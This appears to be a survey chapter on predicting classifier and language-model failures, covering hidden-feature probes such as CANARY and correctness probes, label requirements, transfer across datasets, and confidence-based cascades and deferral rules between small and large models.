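A post-hoc formula uses only a classifier's outputs, and recalibrating a score with an increasing function doesn't change how it ranks inputs. The network's hidden features, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, may contain more information about whether that output is wrong. Much recent work on failure prediction therefore freezes a large pretrained model and trains a small probe on these features.

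The recipe is short. Run the frozen model on labelled examples, save the features, mark each output as right or wrong, and fit a small classifier that predicts the mark. Researchers call this classifier a probe. ConfidNet's first stage was an early example, though it had five layers and predicted the true-class probability. Many current probes have one layer:

$$P(\text{right} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot f + b)}}$$

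Here $f$ is the list of features, $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. A probe is still a learned confidence module, but it may have only a few hundred weights, whereas ConfidNet's copied encoder has millions.

### What the final probabilities leave out

In the earlier two-class example, two groups share an MSP of 0.9 but have accuracies of 95% and 70%. Suppose the more accurate group consists of sharp images and the other of blurred ones. The last layer receives two features: $f_1$, which indicates the class, and $f_2$, which is 1 for blurred images and 0 for sharp ones.

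The last layer cannot make good use of $f_2$. It adds up weighted features, so a weight on $f_2$ would push every blurred image towards the same class instead of lowering confidence in whichever class the image gets. The log-odds of a right answer are 2.94 for the sharp group and 0.85 for the blurred one, and a probe can capture this difference with a weight of −2.10 on $f_2$.

Shin and Kim (2026) make the argument geometrically in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. For a given image, a small change in the features alters MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction. In a Vision Transformer with 768 features, small changes in the other 767 directions barely affect MSP. Those directions could hold information that MSP misses, but they might have nothing to do with errors.

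This network computes 1,000 logits from 768 features, so the last layer can preserve all the information in the features. In that case, information is lost only when MSP reduces the logits to one number, and a learned function of all the logits could in principle recover some of it.

### CANARY, a distance added to MSP

Shin and Kim's CANARY measures how unusual an image's features are for the class the classifier chose, rather than predicting errors directly. It then combines this measure with MSP.

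1. Take the second-to-last layer's features for every training image that the classifier labels correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA). Remove those directions and keep the rest, called the residual.
2. Store these residuals by class. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one in the predicted class.
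3. Convert the distance to $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. Convert MSP to a share $s_m$ on the same scale, where a high value again means a typical, probably correct image.
4. Compute the score $w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$, with a weight $w$ tuned on validation images.

An image with $s_m = 0.6$ and $s_r = 0.02$ has a fairly high MSP but very unusual features. At $w = 0.7$, it scores −1.53, while an image with $s_m = 0.2$ and $s_r = 0.5$ scores −1.33, so the system rejects the one with unusual features first. At $w = 0.95$, the scores are −0.68 and −1.56, and the order reverses. Shin and Kim's tuning set $w$ to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, where MSP ranks errors relatively poorly, and up to 0.95 for classifiers where MSP ranks them well.

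The CANARY paper describes its method as training-free. No part of it learns by gradient descent, and the classifier never changes. But CANARY falls somewhere between a probe and a fixed formula, because its PCA directions and stored residuals come from labelled training images, and tuning $w$ requires labelled validation images.

Shin and Kim argue that the 512 main directions can be removed, even though they carry most of the variation, because they mostly separate the classes, which MSP already reflects. When they used the distance alone, comparing an image only with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised failure AUROC by 5.6 points. With MSP added, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points. They kept the class-specific comparison because it worked better on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

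The table gives averages over 77 test sets: ImageNet-A, a set of drawings and other renditions, and 75 sets of corrupted images from ImageNet-C. Excess AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and failure AUROC is in per cent.

| Classifier | Excess AURC, MSP / CANARY | Failure AUROC, MSP / CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2 / 57.8 | 85.37 / 85.45 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 / 56.9 | 85.31 / 85.76 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5 / 78.0 | 83.18 / 84.06 |

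CANARY's gains were larger for classifiers whose MSP ranked errors less well on ordinary ImageNet images. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law and checked it with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in fine-tuning. On the harder sets, CANARY added 0.08 points for the version whose MSP had a failure AUROC of 87.8% on ordinary images, and 0.42 points for the version with 86.5%. A user could therefore measure MSP's failure AUROC on ordinary validation images to predict roughly whether CANARY is worth adding.

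CANARY does not always improve much on a weak MSP, though. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, MSP had a failure AUROC of 78.7% for one network, and CANARY raised it only to 78.8%. The residual distance alone scored about 55% to 57% on the two CIFAR networks, compared with about 75% on Vision Transformer features, so it had little to add.

CANARY's most practical property is that it rarely does worse than MSP. Across five classifiers with 77 test sets each, it matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 cases, and the three losses were negligible. Distance scores that don't use MSP are much riskier. One that compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the full feature space had a failure AUROC of 49.4% on ViT-B/16, no better than chance.

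Shin and Kim compare CANARY with 19 methods, but not with the logit margin or the $p$-norm formula. Those formulas fix MSP's poor performance on closely related EfficientNets without using the features, so some of CANARY's gain on EfficientNet-B4 might be available from the logits alone. A known limitation of CANARY is that it cannot flag an image whose features look typical of the wrong class, because the image's distance will be small.

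### A 3D model with no confidence in its camera positions

Probes have made a much larger difference for VGGT, a network that predicts a scene's 3D shape and the position of each camera from photographs. VGGT outputs a confidence for every point in the scene but none for the cameras. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested whether its features reveal when it has placed the cameras wrongly.

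Srinivasan and Nordström used HardMatch, a set of deliberately difficult photograph pairs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. People had marked matching points in each pair. If the predicted cameras are right, the match for a point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. A pair counted as a failure when the points missed their lines by a median of more than 50 pixels, which happened on 34.9% of 903 pairs.

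One probe averages VGGT's features over each image and then over the pair, reduces them to 128 numbers with PCA and applies logistic regression. Each test pair belonged to a category, such as drawings or star fields, that was absent from the probe's training data. The probe predicted failures with an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's confidence in its points.

Unlike VGGT's confidence, the probe was trained on failure labels, which might explain the gap. To check this, Srinivasan and Nordström trained another classifier on the same labels, using everything VGGT outputs, including both cameras and all its confidence values. It scored 77.7%. The features held useful information that was mostly missing from the outputs.

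The next table divides the pairs into quarters by VGGT's own confidence and gives the failure AUROC within each quarter, in per cent.

| Pairs, by VGGT's confidence | VGGT's confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 47 | 90 |
| Second quarter | 61 | 91 |
| Third quarter | 64 | 92 |
| Highest quarter | 57 | 82 |

The near-chance figures for VGGT's confidence are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because even a good score ranks less well within a narrow band of its own values. VGGT's confidence does work across bands, with the failure rate falling from 64% in the lowest quarter to 6% in the highest. The more important result is that the probe still ranks pairs well when their confidence is similar. The highest quarter has only about 14 failures, so its figures are rough.

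If a system abstains on half the pairs and keeps those with the best probe scores, 3.8% of the kept pairs fail, which is roughly 17 bad camera placements. If it instead keeps the half with the highest confidence from VGGT itself, 12.4% fail, or roughly 56. Over all coverages, the AURC was 0.096 for the probe, 0.154 for VGGT's confidence and 0.070 for a perfect ranking.

The outputs lack this information because VGGT learned its confidence so that training would give less weight to points that are hard to place. A point can be easy to place within one photograph even when the network has misjudged how the two photographs fit together. The location of the signal supports this explanation and shows that the probe does more than recognise difficult photographs. Probes on the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded 65.2%. Probes on the layers that combine the photographs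 stayed below 70% for the first 11 blocks, then rose to 93% by block 15.

A second 3D model, π³, showed the same pattern, with 91.7% for the probe and 62.2% for the model's own confidence. In both cases, however, the probe is compared with a confidence score that was not meant to measure camera errors. MSP is a stronger baseline because it at least concerns the prediction that might be wrong.

### Correctness probes in language models

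Language models have three main kinds of confidence score. The first is the answer probability, which comes from the softmax over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen option, a form of maximum softmax probability (MSP). The second is stated confidence, which is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The third comes from a correctness probe, which uses the model's hidden features to predict whether its answer is correct.

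In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe for correctness with the answer probability on 1,000 difficult four-option factual questions. They applied the probe to the features of Google's Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the answer probability's 0.62.

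They also repeated the questions with a fifth option that let Gemma abstain. Answer probability and stated confidence both helped predict when it would. After controlling for those two, the remaining correctness signal in the features predicted Gemma's abstentions with an AUROC of 0.51, which is practically chance. This result concerns the model's own choice to abstain, not how well an engineer would do by setting a threshold on the probe, although a probe with an AUROC of 0.59 would clearly not do well.

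Linear probes on the features explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence, but the features held little information about whether the answer was right. That seems plausible for obscure facts, because a model that never learned who won a certain award may have no feature that distinguishes the winner from a believable wrong name. The choice of model mattered much more here than the choice of score. GPT-4o's answer probability reached an AUROC of 0.90 on questions from the same source.

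A model's answer probability can also be a poor guide to when it should abstain. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built 2,079 questions about images and documents and made about 45% unanswerable, for example by masking part of a diagram or hiding a page. They set thresholds on the largest probability from Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, an open model that accepts images. Performance was close to chance, with an area under the curve of 0.48 to 0.51; they put chance at 0.50. The best threshold they found made the system abstain on every question.

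This test measures something different, however, because an unanswerable question has no right option. A model can still put nearly all its probability on the option that best fits what remains of the picture. Madhusudhan and colleagues did not try a probe, so their result shows a weakness of answer probability but not that hidden features would fix it.

Stated confidence gave uneven results in the same study. Madhusudhan and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random decisions and 1 for perfect ones. At the best threshold, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence scored 0.368 on long documents but 0.113 on science questions with images, where the model gave high confidence almost regardless of whether an answer existed. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones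 in all four models they analysed.

The broadest comparison is more favourable to probes. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of linear probe on 19 types of feature from five language models, using seven question sets. When training and test questions came from the same set, hidden features and attention patterns (how strongly the model draws on earlier tokens) were consistently among the best. Features from the output probabilities usually did worse, but adding them to the hidden features reliably helped. In CANARY, too, the combination beat either type alone.

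Bigger probes brought little. Srey and colleagues found that networks with an extra hidden layer or convolutions improved the weak features and hardly changed the strong ones. Two decisions about the data made more difference:

- **Labels.** Probes learned better when another language model judged each training answer than when a program counted its overlapping words with the reference answer.
- **Prompts.** Asking for a one-sentence explanation before the answer often made errors harder to detect from the features, even though accuracy did not fall.

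### How many labelled failures a probe needs

A probe needs relatively few labels, even though it has many input features. Srey and colleagues found that probes performed usefully with 128 to 256 labelled answers and improved only modestly with more. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that about 160 labelled questions were enough to train a robust probe, and that 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540.

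Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. It averages the features over the questions that the model answers correctly, $\mu_+$, and over those it gets wrong, $\mu_-$. The score of a new question is the position of its features $h$ along the line between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)$$

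An average settles down quickly as examples accumulate, which helps to explain the small number of labels.

All these counts come from models that fail often. On HardMatch, 903 labelled pairs contained about 315 failures. Collecting as many from a classifier with 99% accuracy would take about 31,500 labelled images. The same shortage of failures made ConfidNet do worse than MSP when Corbière and colleagues trained it on held-out digits.

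In Srinivasan and Nordström's results on PhotoTourism, a set of landmark photographs, VGGT misjudged the camera's rotation by more than 15 degrees on only 22 of 1,262 pairs. A probe trained on PhotoTourism reached an AUROC of 89.1% for these failures. A probe trained on HardMatch, a harder dataset, reached 97.5%. It had never used a PhotoTourism image but had learned from many more failures. Both figures are uncertain because PhotoTourism has so few failures, but training on failures from a harder dataset looks like a sensible way around the shortage.

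CANARY avoids most of the problem by storing residuals only from correct predictions, which accurate classifiers produce in large numbers. It needs failures only to tune $w$.

### Moving a probe to another task

Training a probe on failures from another dataset works only if the probe still applies to the new data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested them unchanged on five other datasets. The probes use features read after the question but before the model writes anything, so they predict whether the coming answer will be right.

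They compared the probes with stated confidence and with a classifier that uses only the text of the question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their six models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
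| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the classifier that used only the question text did slightly better than the probe, so a good score on familiar data may come largely from learning which topics are hard. Hidden features had an advantage on new subjects, where the text classifier lost much of its accuracy and the probe kept most of its own. A fair test of whether a probe uses information internal to the model therefore requires a change of dataset.

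Nothing worked on GSM8K, and more TriviaQA questions did not help, so the probe's failure was not simply due to a lack of data. Stated confidence beat the probe in a few cases. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on simple arithmetic, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the probe. The study does not compare these results with answer probability, because it stops before the model answers.

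A probe trained on one mathematics dataset can work on another. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a small neural network that uses a model's hidden state to predict whether its reasoning will end in a correct answer. The network transferred between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, without retraining and beat every baseline in both directions. Performance dropped slightly more from OlympiadBench to GSM8K than in the other direction.

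Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for probes trained on one of three datasets and tested on the others without refitting. For a Llama model, accuracy was 18.9 points above the majority guess (always "right" or always "wrong", whichever is more common) on the probe's own dataset and 15.2 points above it on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the average transferred probe did worse than the majority guess. These figures measure accuracy at a fixed cut-off. If a model is right much less often on the new dataset, a probe can fall below the majority guess while still ranking answers fairly well, and a new cut-off would recover part of the loss.

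Srey and colleagues did measure ranking, and it also dropped clearly between datasets and further between kinds of task, such as from open questions to multiple choice. Raw hidden features lost much of their lead, while simpler summaries, such as the ten largest token probabilities or how much features vary between layers, kept more of their performance. Larger probes generally transferred worse. The probe that performs best on familiar data may therefore be the wrong one to deploy.

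They also trained probes on all seven question sets and applied them to single factual claims in longer texts about people, places and other subjects. The results were modest. On Qwen, these probes were among the strongest methods, but on Gemma and Llama, scores that needed no training often did as well or better. Some combinations of feature and subject performed close to chance.

The features may still contain the information even though transfer failed. Srinivasan and Nordström tested the HardMatch probe on ScanNet, a set of indoor photographs. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for two kinds of failure.

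| Failure on ScanNet | Cases | HardMatch probe | VGGT's confidence | Probe trained on ScanNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation wrong by more than 5 degrees | 32 | 79.5 | 58.7 | 82.3 |
| Rotation or direction of movement wrong by more than 15 degrees | 115 | 44.2 | 63.6 | 91.0 |

Nearly all of the 115 larger failures were errors in the direction of movement, mostly between cameras that had barely moved. The probe trained on HardMatch, which has wide changes of viewpoint, ranked these new failures slightly worse than chance. A probe trained on ScanNet detected them easily from the same features. VGGT evidently represents the two kinds of failure along different directions in its features, and a linear probe learns only the directions that separate failures in its training data.

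Factual and mathematical errors may be separate in language models for the same reason. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. The probe trained on TriviaQA, their broadest dataset, transferred best. If one probe must handle varied inputs, collecting several kinds of failure probably helps more than collecting many examples of one kind.

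### What probes cost

None of these methods retrains the main model, and the additions are small. The VGGT probe has 128 weights and a constant after its PCA step. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, but they spent most of their computing time running the language models to collect features and answers. CANARY stores about 0.6 gigabytes of residuals for ImageNet.

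A linear probe adds little more than one weighted sum per input, because the model has already computed the features. CANARY adds about 50 microseconds for a single image, or under 2 microseconds per image in large batches. A probe that uses only the question can even save computation, since the system can abstain before the model generates an answer.

Labels cost more, and the number needed depends on how often the model fails. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a probe on a model that fails often, but an accurate model may need tens of thousands to produce the same number of failures. Setting the threshold takes further examples, and a new kind of task may require new examples for both training and setting the threshold. CANARY also needs the features of a labelled training set, which the user of a downloaded model may not have.

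The strictest requirement for a probe is access to the model's internals. A probe works with open weights or on a company's own systems, but not through an interface that returns only text. Most such interfaces to leading language models don't provide token probabilities either. Srey and colleagues tried to get around this by passing a closed model's text through an open model and probing the open model's features. They regard the results as promising, but such a probe has no access to the state of the model that wrote the text.

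Another option replaces hidden features with a record of past results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, store a model's earlier tasks together with its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model gave a similar confidence, and computes its success rate on them. It then shows the model these cases, asks for a revised confidence and averages that with the success rate. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this average ranked answers at least as well as self-consistency, which generates ten answers and measures how far they agree. On agent tasks, abstaining on the least confident 10% of cases raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 points. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does need past tasks labeled as successes or failures.

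## Cascades, where the alternative to answering is a second model

When a classifier declines an input, the input often goes to a larger model instead of a person. In a two-model cascade, a small model receives every input first and either answers or passes the input to a larger model, which always answers. If the small model handles most inputs, the average compute per input stays low, and accuracy can approach or exceed that of the larger model.

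The usual rule defers to the second model whenever the first model's maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls below a threshold, though any other confidence score could replace MSP. These scores estimate only whether the first model is right, but the value of deferring also depends on whether the second model would do better.

### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues derive the best possible rule for when to defer to the second model in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the first and second models, respectively, answer input $x$ correctly. An error adds 1 to the loss, and calling the second model adds $c$.

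The expected cost of keeping the first answer is $1 - \eta_1(x)$. The expected cost of deferring is $1 - \eta_2(x) + c$. If $r(x)$ is 1 for deferred inputs and 0 for the others, the average cost of the system is

$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}[1 - \eta_1(x)] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x)\,(\eta_1(x) - \eta_2(x) + c)\bigr]$$

The rule has no effect on the first term. The second term is lowest when $r(x) = 1$ on exactly the inputs where the inner bracket is negative, so the system should defer when

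$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

If the share of deferred inputs is limited and deferrals carry no penalty, the system should defer the inputs with the largest positive gain $\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x)$ until it reaches the limit. If each deferral instead carries a penalty $c$ and the second model is always right, the system should defer when $\eta_1(x) < 1 - c$, which is Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining.

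Two inputs show how this differs from deferring on low confidence.

| Input | First model right | Second model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| B | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

A confidence rule defers A first because the first model is less reliable there, but the second model is no more accurate on A. Suppose half of all inputs resemble A, half resemble B, and the budget allows the system to defer half. Deferring the A inputs leaves accuracy at 60%, while deferring the B inputs raises it to 72.5%, the same as calling the second model on every input.

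Better failure prediction would not help in this example. The confidence rule already uses the exact probability that the first model is right, which is what ConfidNet and the probes try to estimate, and it still defers the wrong inputs.

### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on $\eta_1$ matches the optimal rule at every deferral rate if $\eta_1$ and $\eta_1 - \eta_2$ put all inputs in the same order. The simplest case is a second model that has the same chance of being right on every input, say 90%. The gain from deferring is then $0.9 - \eta_1$, which is largest where the first model is weakest.

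The first model's confidence can still rank inputs correctly for deferral when the second model also does worse on hard inputs, as long as the second model's reliability varies less than the first's. Suppose the first model is right 40% of the time on a hard input and 80% on an easy one, while the second is right 70% and 90% of the time. Deferring gains 30 points on the hard input and 10 on the easy one, so confidence gives the right order. Between A and B, the first model improves by only 20 points and the second by 45, so confidence gives the wrong order.

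This condition concerns the true probabilities. In practice, the MSP can also rank the first model's own errors badly, and a better confidence score would help with that problem.

### Learning the gain from deferring

When the condition fails, the system needs to estimate the gain. Running the second model on every input would remove the saving, so Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network $g$ on held-out examples, using both models' answers and the correct labels. Once in use, $g$ receives only the first model's outputs. They compare three training targets for $g$.

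| Name | Target for $g(x)$ | Defer when |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, otherwise 0 | $g(x) > c$ |
| Diff-Prob | The second model's true-class probability minus the first's | $g(x) > c$ |
| MaxProb | The second model's MSP | $g(x)$ minus the first model's MSP exceeds $c$ |

With unlimited data, minimizing the squared loss for Diff-01 makes $g$ converge to $\eta_2 - \eta_1$, the quantity in the optimal rule. Diff-Prob's target is more detailed, like ConfidNet's, but it also includes the errors in both models' probabilities. MaxProb relies on the second model's confidence, which can be high on inputs that the model never learned to classify.

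Each of these rules is a learned confidence module, although the paper calls them "post-hoc". The module's network takes the first model's entropy, ten largest probabilities and predicted class as input. The predicted class is useful because MSP discards it. If the second model specialises in dogs, "poodle, 60%" and "teapot, 60%" should lead to different decisions even though they have the same MSP.

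The network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units. It has about 66,000 weights for ImageNet and 8,000 for CIFAR-100, and adds very little computation per input. Training takes a few minutes and does not need a GPU. Labelled data is the larger requirement, at 10,000 held-out images for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-100. Replacing the second model would also require retraining $g$, because the target depends on both models.

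### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues built three settings in which confidence should fail. They plotted accuracy against the share of deferred inputs, and the learned rules did better than confidence in all three.

In the first setting, the second model specializes in dogs. The first model, a small MobileNet V2, was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The second, a larger EfficientNet-B0, was trained on every image from the 119 dog classes but only 4% or 2% of the other images. When the small model has low confidence on a photograph of a teapot, the confidence rule passes it to the larger one, which is even worse at recognizing teapots. The learned rules deferred images of dogs instead, and their advantage was clearest when few images could be deferred.

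Noisy labels produce inputs like A. The researchers gave random labels to the CIFAR-100 training images from 10 or 25 classes, then trained an 8-layer and a 14-layer network on them. Neither network can predict a random label, so deferring these images doesn't improve accuracy. The confidence rule defers them anyway because the first network has low confidence on them, while the learned rules could leave them with the first network and defer other images instead. Diff-01 also clearly beat confidence on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with a noise rate of 60%.

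Deferring a degraded input to the larger model can be similarly wasteful. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) proposes a two-threshold rule that calls the larger model only when the input is unfamiliar to the small model and contains little noise. The rule needs labelled or otherwise representative calibration data, but no further training.

To test distribution shift, Jitkrittum and colleagues cut some CIFAR-100 classes from 500 training images to 50 and tested on equal numbers from every class. The 56-layer second network did better on the rare classes than the 8-layer first one, and Diff-01 learned to defer images from those classes.

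The learned rules brought little or no benefit in standard settings. When both ImageNet models had trained on all the images, the first model's confidence was highly competitive. Even a rule that used the second model's actual confidence barely improved on it, which left little room for a learned rule to do better. The same was true of ordinary CIFAR-100 with the 8-layer and 56-layer networks. Confidence also performed well on MNIST, with a tiny first network and a highly accurate second one.

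There are two likely reasons. If the second model's probabilities are accurate, they estimate the same quantities as the first model's, so a small network trained on the first model's outputs can add little. Alternatively, the second model's errors may be impossible to predict from those outputs. The best estimate of its reliability is then a constant, and the deferral rule reduces to the confidence rule.

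A learned rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, the difference between the two models became harder to predict. Diff-01 did well on its own training images but failed to generalise, even though the network was small.

These experiments suggest checking, before training anything, how often only the second model is right at each level of the first model's confidence. This requires running both models on a labelled sample. In the dog-specialist setting, the first model's uncertainty systematically overstated how often only the second model was right.

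### Exits inside a single network

An early-exit network is a cascade within one model. It has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers, and computation stops at the first classifier whose MSP exceeds a threshold. If it continues, the network runs only the remaining layers, because they build on features it has already computed.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that calibrating each classifier, a common way to try to improve exit decisions, is not enough. An exit that is right on 75% of images and reports a confidence of 0.75 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold stops either all the images or none. If every exit instead gave the exact class probabilities, all the exits would give the same output and the later layers would be useless.

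Calibrating an exit also doesn't account for whether later exits can classify the input correctly. Kubaty and colleagues call an image "futile" if no exit can classify it correctly. A calibrated exit gives such an image low confidence, so the image passes through the whole network and still gets a wrong label. The optimal cascade rule would stop at once, as it would for input A.

Their alternative, Early-Exit Failure Prediction (EEFP), evaluates an exit's confidence by whether the current classifier is right, whether a later one could be right, and how much extra computation continuing would take. In their experiments, networks with higher EEFP scores performed better, while calibration measures did not reflect these differences. A lightweight correction based on the same principle gave better trade-offs between computation and accuracy than calibration did.

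The name EEFP comes from the work of Corbière and colleagues, but its target is different. An ordinary failure predictor should give a futile image a low score, whereas EEFP rewards a high one. High confidence then means that the network should stop, even though its answer may be wrong. A system that must also abstain on doubtful answers would need a separate score.

### What a language model's doubt reveals about a larger model

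When a small language model answers wrongly, deferring to a larger one often does not help, because the larger model is wrong too. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters on 250 maths word problems from GSM8K. The small model was right on 37.2% of the problems and the large one on 48.4%. At least one was right on 57.2%, so deferring could have corrected the small model's answer on only 20% of the problems.

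These figures imply that the large model corrected the small one on 20.0% of the problems, only about a third of the small model's errors, and was wrong where the small one was right on 8.8%. If the budget allows deferral on 20% of the problems, a cascade that detects the small model's errors perfectly but chooses among them at random would reach about 43.6% accuracy, compared with 57.2% if it deferred the errors that the large model corrects.

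Pishehvar and colleagues used a version of semantic entropy as their main score. The small model answers each problem ten times, a second program groups answers with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy of the group sizes. This score had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors but 0.734 for detecting problems that only the large model solved.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives an identity that explains why good failure prediction may bring a modest gain. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two models' accuracies. Let $\text{AUROC}_1$ measure how well the first model's confidence separates its own right and wrong answers, and $\text{AUROC}_2$ how well the same confidence separates the second model's. Averaged over all deferral rates, the accuracy gain over deferring at random is

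$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(\text{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(\text{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A score that mostly reflects how hard a question is will raise both terms, because both models do worse on hard questions. In the GSM8K test, $\text{AUROC}_2$ was 0.639, so the identity gives $8.7 - 3.5 = 5.2$ points. The gains that Pishehvar and colleagues measured at different deferral rates average about 5.3 points.

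They also tested whether their score reflected more than question difficulty. On artificial arithmetic problems, it detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while a count of digits and operations, which requires no model, reached 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, semantic entropy beat a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the reference solution (0.871 against 0.649).

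### Paying for the signal

The GSM8K cascade worked best when it deferred 56% of the problems, reaching 52.8% accuracy. This was higher than the large model's accuracy because the small model correctly answered some problems that the large one would have got wrong. But the cascade cost more than using the large model alone. If one large-model answer costs as much as 12 small-model answers, ten small-model samples plus the deferrals cost as much as 16.7 small-model answers per problem, compared with 12 for always calling the large model.

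Drawing $k$ samples from the small model and deferring a share $r$ of questions to the large one saves money only if a large-model answer costs more than $k/(1-r)$ small-model answers. With five samples instead of ten, the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was practically unchanged, and at some thresholds the cascade matched or beat the large model's accuracy at a cost of 9.8 to 11.6 units. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) compares answers from several different small models instead of repeated answers from one, but those models must also run before the system can decide whether to defer.

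A score that needs no extra computation can be the better choice even if it ranks inputs less well. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares entropy, which the small model's first pass already provides, with a score that needs an extra pass to test how the order of the answer options affects the model. The second score was better when the system deferred the same share of questions with either score. With total computation held equal, the system could defer more questions using entropy, and it reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 56.7% using the second score.

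Scores that need little extra computation do not always work, however. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports near-zero average token entropy for both right and wrong answers, so a threshold on that score cannot separate them.

### Learned deferral for language models

Bouchard provides the most direct test of learned deferral against fixed formulas. The study used eight language models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, short factual questions, mathematics and programming. For each budget, it used half of the questions to search for the best pair of models and the threshold, then tested them on the other half.

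The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, over the best single model within the budget. The first column of results shows the best of five formulas based on token probabilities. The others show learned scores that predict either whether the current model is right or how much the next model would improve on it, as in Diff-01. Their inputs are either the values of the five formulas or embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the question and answer text.

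| Benchmark | Best formula | Correctness, from formulas | Gain, from formulas | Correctness, from embeddings | Gain, from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Predicting the gain instead of correctness improved results in eight of ten comparisons and worsened them only slightly in the other two, which supports the optimal rule. The benefit was largest with embeddings, which can encode what a question is about. The embedding-based gain score beat the best formula by at most 0.7 points on three benchmarks and trailed it by 1.6 on MMLU. The comparison slightly favours the formulas because the best one was picked after seeing the results, but they also need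 no training.

Allowing more than two models did not improve average test accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The embedding-based gain score did especially badly with a third model, losing up to 2.24 points compared with the two-model version. Choosing among more models and thresholds makes overfitting easier, though Bouchard found only small gains from a third model even without overfitting.

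*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning when to defer that uses the strong model's answers in place of ground-truth labels. Its score is the probability that the strong model disagrees with the weak model's answer, minus the probability that two answers from the strong model disagree.

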